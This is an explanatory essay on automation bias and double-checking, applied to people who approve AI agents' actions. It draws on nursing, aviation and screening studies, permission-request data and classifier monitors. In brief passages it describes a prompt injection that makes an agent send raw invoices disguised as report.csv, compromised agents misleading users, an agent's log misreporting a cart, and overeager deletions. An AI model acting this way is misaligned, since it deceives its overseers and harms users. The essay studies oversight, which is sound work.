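The same software can act as an independent check or prime the person using it, depending mainly on when that person sees its output. If a radiologist reads a scan, records an opinion and only then sees the AI's result, the two opinions are separate, and a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. If the AI has already marked a suspicious area, the radiologist starts with an expectation, like the nurse who hears the dose before looking at the syringe.

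A machine can also prime people by displaying nothing. Skitka's students missed events that the aid didn't flag because they had come to treat the absence of a message as a sign that nothing was happening. Similarly, a reader can take a scan with no marks as a sign that nothing is wrong, even if the software is meant only as a backup.

Skitka's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If an aid missed 60 of 1,000 events, the same proportion as in the experiment, people relying on it would overlook about 41% of those 60, or about 25 events. People who watched as closely as the unaided students would overlook 3%, or about 2. The aid is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how it changes the person's attention.

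In breast screening, the choice of procedure can determine whether the two readings stay separate. Software could replace the second reader and judge each mammogram without showing its result to the first reader, with a third reader settling any disagreement. This would keep the readings separate, as in blinded double reading, which did better in the Dutch study. If software instead marked each image before anyone read it, the procedure would be closer to unblinded reading.

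A third option is for software to sort the images, sending those it rates as low-risk to one reader and the rest to two. This saves work where cancer is least likely. But the single reader may realise that the software found nothing suspicious, and may look less carefully. Hiding the rating would not help much if the reader could infer it from the number of readers assigned. Mixing some high-risk images in with those sent to a single reader would make that inference less reliable.

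Timing isn't enough if the person and the machine rely on the same faulty source. In the earlier case of the mistaken order for 100 units of insulin, the nurse had no influence on the barcode system, but the system still confirmed the dose because it relied on the same order. A machine is most useful as a separate check when it uses different information from the person or tends to make different mistakes with the same information.

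Separation also has drawbacks. Someone who must form an opinion before seeing the machine's output loses its help in deciding where to look, and in Skitka's experiment that help made a difference of 11 events in every 88. Working separately also takes longer, which may be acceptable for a scan that can wait until the afternoon but not for a cockpit warning. The person and the machine will also disagree more often, and many of those disagreements will be false alarms that somebody has to resolve.

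A second person could provide some of both benefits if one person worked with the machine's output and the other worked directly from the gauges, the scan or the original order without seeing that output. In the experiments by Skitka and by Cymek and colleagues, both partners had the same aid, so the results show the effect of adding a second person in the same position as the first. The experiments did not test a pair in which one person had never seen the machine's answer.

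## What this predicts for people who approve an AI system's actions

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Before it takes certain actions, such as running a command, sending a payment or changing a record, it must stop and get approval from one person, or in some organisations two. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in which a coding agent asks to run a command halfway through a task and the developer accepts or refuses.

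The AI agent is like a nurse who prepares a dose, and the approver is like the colleague who checks it. The evidence from wards, cockpits and laboratories suggests five things about how well human approval will work.

### Five predictions

Approval is likely to become routine when the agent is usually right. Factory inspectors did worst when defects were rare. If the same is true of people who approve an agent's actions, they will pay less attention as the agent improves.

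A second approver should reduce missed errors by less than multiplying the two approvers' miss rates suggests. In the 2026 simulation trial, the second nurse missed about two-thirds of the errors the first had missed, roughly twice a single nurse's miss rate. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs who shared an automated aid made about as many errors as people working alone.

Approvers who see only the agent's description of an action should miss more errors than those who see the action itself. They are like the colleague who hears "This is 5 units of insulin" and never opens the order. The Dutch screening programme found a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision.

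The approver's experience should matter, since a second check helped experienced nurses but not early-career ones. The trial could not separate the effect of knowing the work from the effect of practice at checking. Someone who uses a coding agent every day can have a lot of practice at approving its actions without being able to write the code.

Finally, a few well-chosen approvals should work better than many. ISMP and the aviation researchers both recommend this approach, but the hospital studies never tested whether it raises detection rates, so this prediction has the weakest support.

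### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and one approver catches 60% of the harmful ones.

| Approvers | Calculation | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 × 40% | 8 |
| Two, fully independent | 8 × 40% | About 3 |
| Two, as dependent as the nurses in 2026 | 8 × 66% | About 5 |
| Two who share a blind spot completely | 8 × 100% | 8 |

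In the third row, the second approver reviews nearly 1,000 actions and stops about three more harmful ones. At half a minute per review, that takes about eight hours, or about three hours for each harmful action stopped. That time may be well spent on large payments but wasted on edits to a draft.

Two approvers also refuse more harmless actions, because either can block an action. If each wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 harmless actions and their mistakes are unrelated, wrongful refusals rise from 49 with one approver to about 96 with two.

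The case in the last row can happen even if the approvers never speak to each other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so two people who see only this request will probably both say yes.

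People can also miss the same error because they all trust the same records. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute this partly to people accepting the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them. Another reviewer working from the same figures would have had the same problem.

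### How far sign-off resembles a nurse's check

A nurse can compare a dose with a written order, but an approver often has nothing that specific to check against. In one incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approver would have had to judge what the user wanted, which is closer to the plausibility review that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe than to matching a label. In the Toronto simulation, nurses caught none of the 30 inappropriate orders, so approvers may do worse at this kind of judgement than nurses do at comparing doses.

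Approvers can find it hard to tell even what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the paper's 290 reported file problems. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make its effects clear. Like the accident records in aviation, these reports leave out the occasions when an approver prevented a problem.

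Agents may also work faster than people can follow, and watching them is demanding. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative website designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. An agent may control much of what the approver sees, so an attacker who takes it over could mislead the approver. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them.

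Other differences favour sign-off. Many software actions, unlike an urgent dose, can wait an hour for someone to check them properly. A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but an injection is irreversible. Software can also confine an agent to an area where it can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 9,280 stayed inside such an area and needed no approval.

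An organisation can also plant fake requests for harmful actions and record who approves them. Hospitals can do this only in simulations, but an organisation using AI can do it during ordinary work, because its software can block the planted action even if someone approves it. The organisation can then measure detection rates and give each person feedback. In the Berlin experiment, merely expecting individual feedback removed social loafing.

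### Do approvers stop looking?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article reported 93%.

These figures alone don't show that people have stopped checking. In the worked example, a perfect approver would approve 98% of requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

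Tests with planted errors provide much clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the prediction that approval becomes routine, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

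The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. Developers may therefore do better in real work. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

At a detection rate of 13.6%, one approver in the worked example would let through about 17 of the 20 harmful actions. Adding a second, fully independent approver with the same detection rate would reduce this only to about 15. Getting the first approver to check properly would help far more than adding a second who checks as little.

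Developers' own accounts support this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who check the finished code carefully may therefore still approve the steps that produce it without checking them closely, and some of those steps leave no trace in the code.

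Many users also avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Nurses weaken a safeguard in much the same way when they work around a barcode scanner.

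In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new coding sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a separate AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, now decides most requests in place of the user. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A person and a machine as two checkers

The classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers, so Anthropic's figures show how far their misses overlapped.

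| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if each command were a separate test, but it could come from a few harmless-looking commands that appeared many times and that both the classifier and the testers allowed.

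Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The two worked separately and differed far more than two nurses do, but adding the testers still helped less than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

The experiment may understate what a real user can add. According to Anthropic, when the classifier missed dangerous actions in real sessions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Real users know what they meant. The testers had less of this knowledge because they were not working on their own projects.

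None of these experiments had two people approve the same action, so they don't test the prediction about a second human approver. The "about 5" in the worked example still depends on evidence from nurses.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes spreading long tasks over shifts, so that overseers can rest, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. Shifts might reduce fatigue, and separate roles might remove a motive to approve. Neither change would help two people catch an error if both see only that report.csv is going to an approved auditor.

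### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
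| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the fullest information as with a short description. They also took about twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have helped too, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted reduction between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

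The last screen would have shown an approver that the agent had built report.csv from raw invoice rows. But when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people still approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest screens.

These detection rates, from 45% to 76%, are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half the requests were harmful, which gave participants cause to stay alert. The results show that people can judge requests better with more facts, but not that they would keep reading those facts after hundreds of harmless requests.

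The facts on the approver's screen must also be right. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that works out an action's overall effect, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In the study with volunteers, the researchers made sure the screen was correct. In real use, the screen would omit any violation the software missed, so the approver would probably miss it too.

The volunteers' results do not isolate the effect of priming, because the fuller screens added facts instead of changing who described them. A cleaner test would give two groups the same facts, with one group reading them in the agent's words and the other in an independent record.

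Some direct evidence suggests that an agent's account of its actions can mislead people. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent to order a pizza. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

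The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study, 12 people found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly people finish or how sure they feel.

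A machine reviewer can have the same weakness. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, when the classifier could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing had influenced the classifier's decisions, but the shorter text may also have been easier to judge.

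### Which kind of experience helps

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to write small programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%), although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

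Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. These results support the prediction about experience, but suggest that the relevant experience is in doing the work itself.

People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, much like the Swiss nurses who were sure they caught every important inconsistency. Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

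People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. They seem to move from checking before each step, as the nurse's colleague does, towards watching and stepping in, as the pilot monitoring does. These figures do not show whether they catch more errors that way.

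Knowing about the risks apparently isn't enough to make people review actions closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, though the developers who knew may also have used agents more. In some scenarios tested by Li and colleagues, specialists were more easily misled than others.

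People may be more attentive for a short time after they see a failure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an obvious failure that the checks revealed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because there were few cases and participants did no better overall after an obvious failure than before one. If the effect is real, organisations that plant errors to keep approvers alert would have to do so often.

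### Do fewer requests help?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

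One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let 8 routine actions through and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
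|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so people judged every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model | 10 | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with the AI model comes closest to the selective checking that ISMP recommends, because these people saw every action that went too far and fewer routine ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for those who judged everything, but blocked slightly fewer of the actions that went too far. The difference in blocking is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign that seeing fewer requests improved detection.

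The study is a weak test of fatigue, because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. Its definition of overreach is also open to dispute, because it includes calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Of the people who judged every action, 88% allowed that call. Excluding it, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

The participants who made their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach requests that reached them. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything serious, as a nurse may rely on a colleague's check. Yan did not test this explanation. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some of this group later than the others.

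Reviewing fewer actions worked better in a computer simulation of long sessions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and whose reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer saw all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only 64% of the actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This benefit results from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows only how fewer reviews could make a system safer.

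Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but even at the start they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. If that figure is typical, preventing fatigue would at best keep approvers at a rate where they miss five dangerous commands in six. Sending people fewer requests would help much only if it also made them check each one more carefully.

Choosing a better moment to ask for approval may help more than asking less often. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan just to change a detail.

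*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not similarly improve people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible. This fits ISMP's preference for preventing errors over catching them.

Companies agree more about the problem than about what to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, while Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft's approach depends on correctly identifying those actions, since reviewers cannot catch a harmful action they never see. In Yan's study, the filter sent all seven harmful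 actions to review. In a separate test of software that sorts tools by their consequences, Yan found that a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### A law that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act requires a double-check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database to find out who someone is. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone.

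The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in these areas can be among the most harmful.

The requirement is not yet in force. The Act's rules for this category of high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper.

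The word "separately" rules out one person signing for both. It does not clearly require an independent double-check, because the article does not forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided, or require either person to judge the images before seeing the system's answer. Both people are confirming a match the software has already proposed, so they may start with the same expectation.

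The Act's explanatory recital 73 allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic records of the separate verifications could be enough. Such records would show that two people had confirmed a match, but the Sydney ward study found that two-person checks were almost never independent.

An organisation could go further than the Act requires by placing the proposed match among several similar faces and asking each person to choose, without revealing the software's choice or the other person's. Unless all three choices matched, someone would have to look again. This would keep the judgements separate, though a poor image could still mislead both people and the software.
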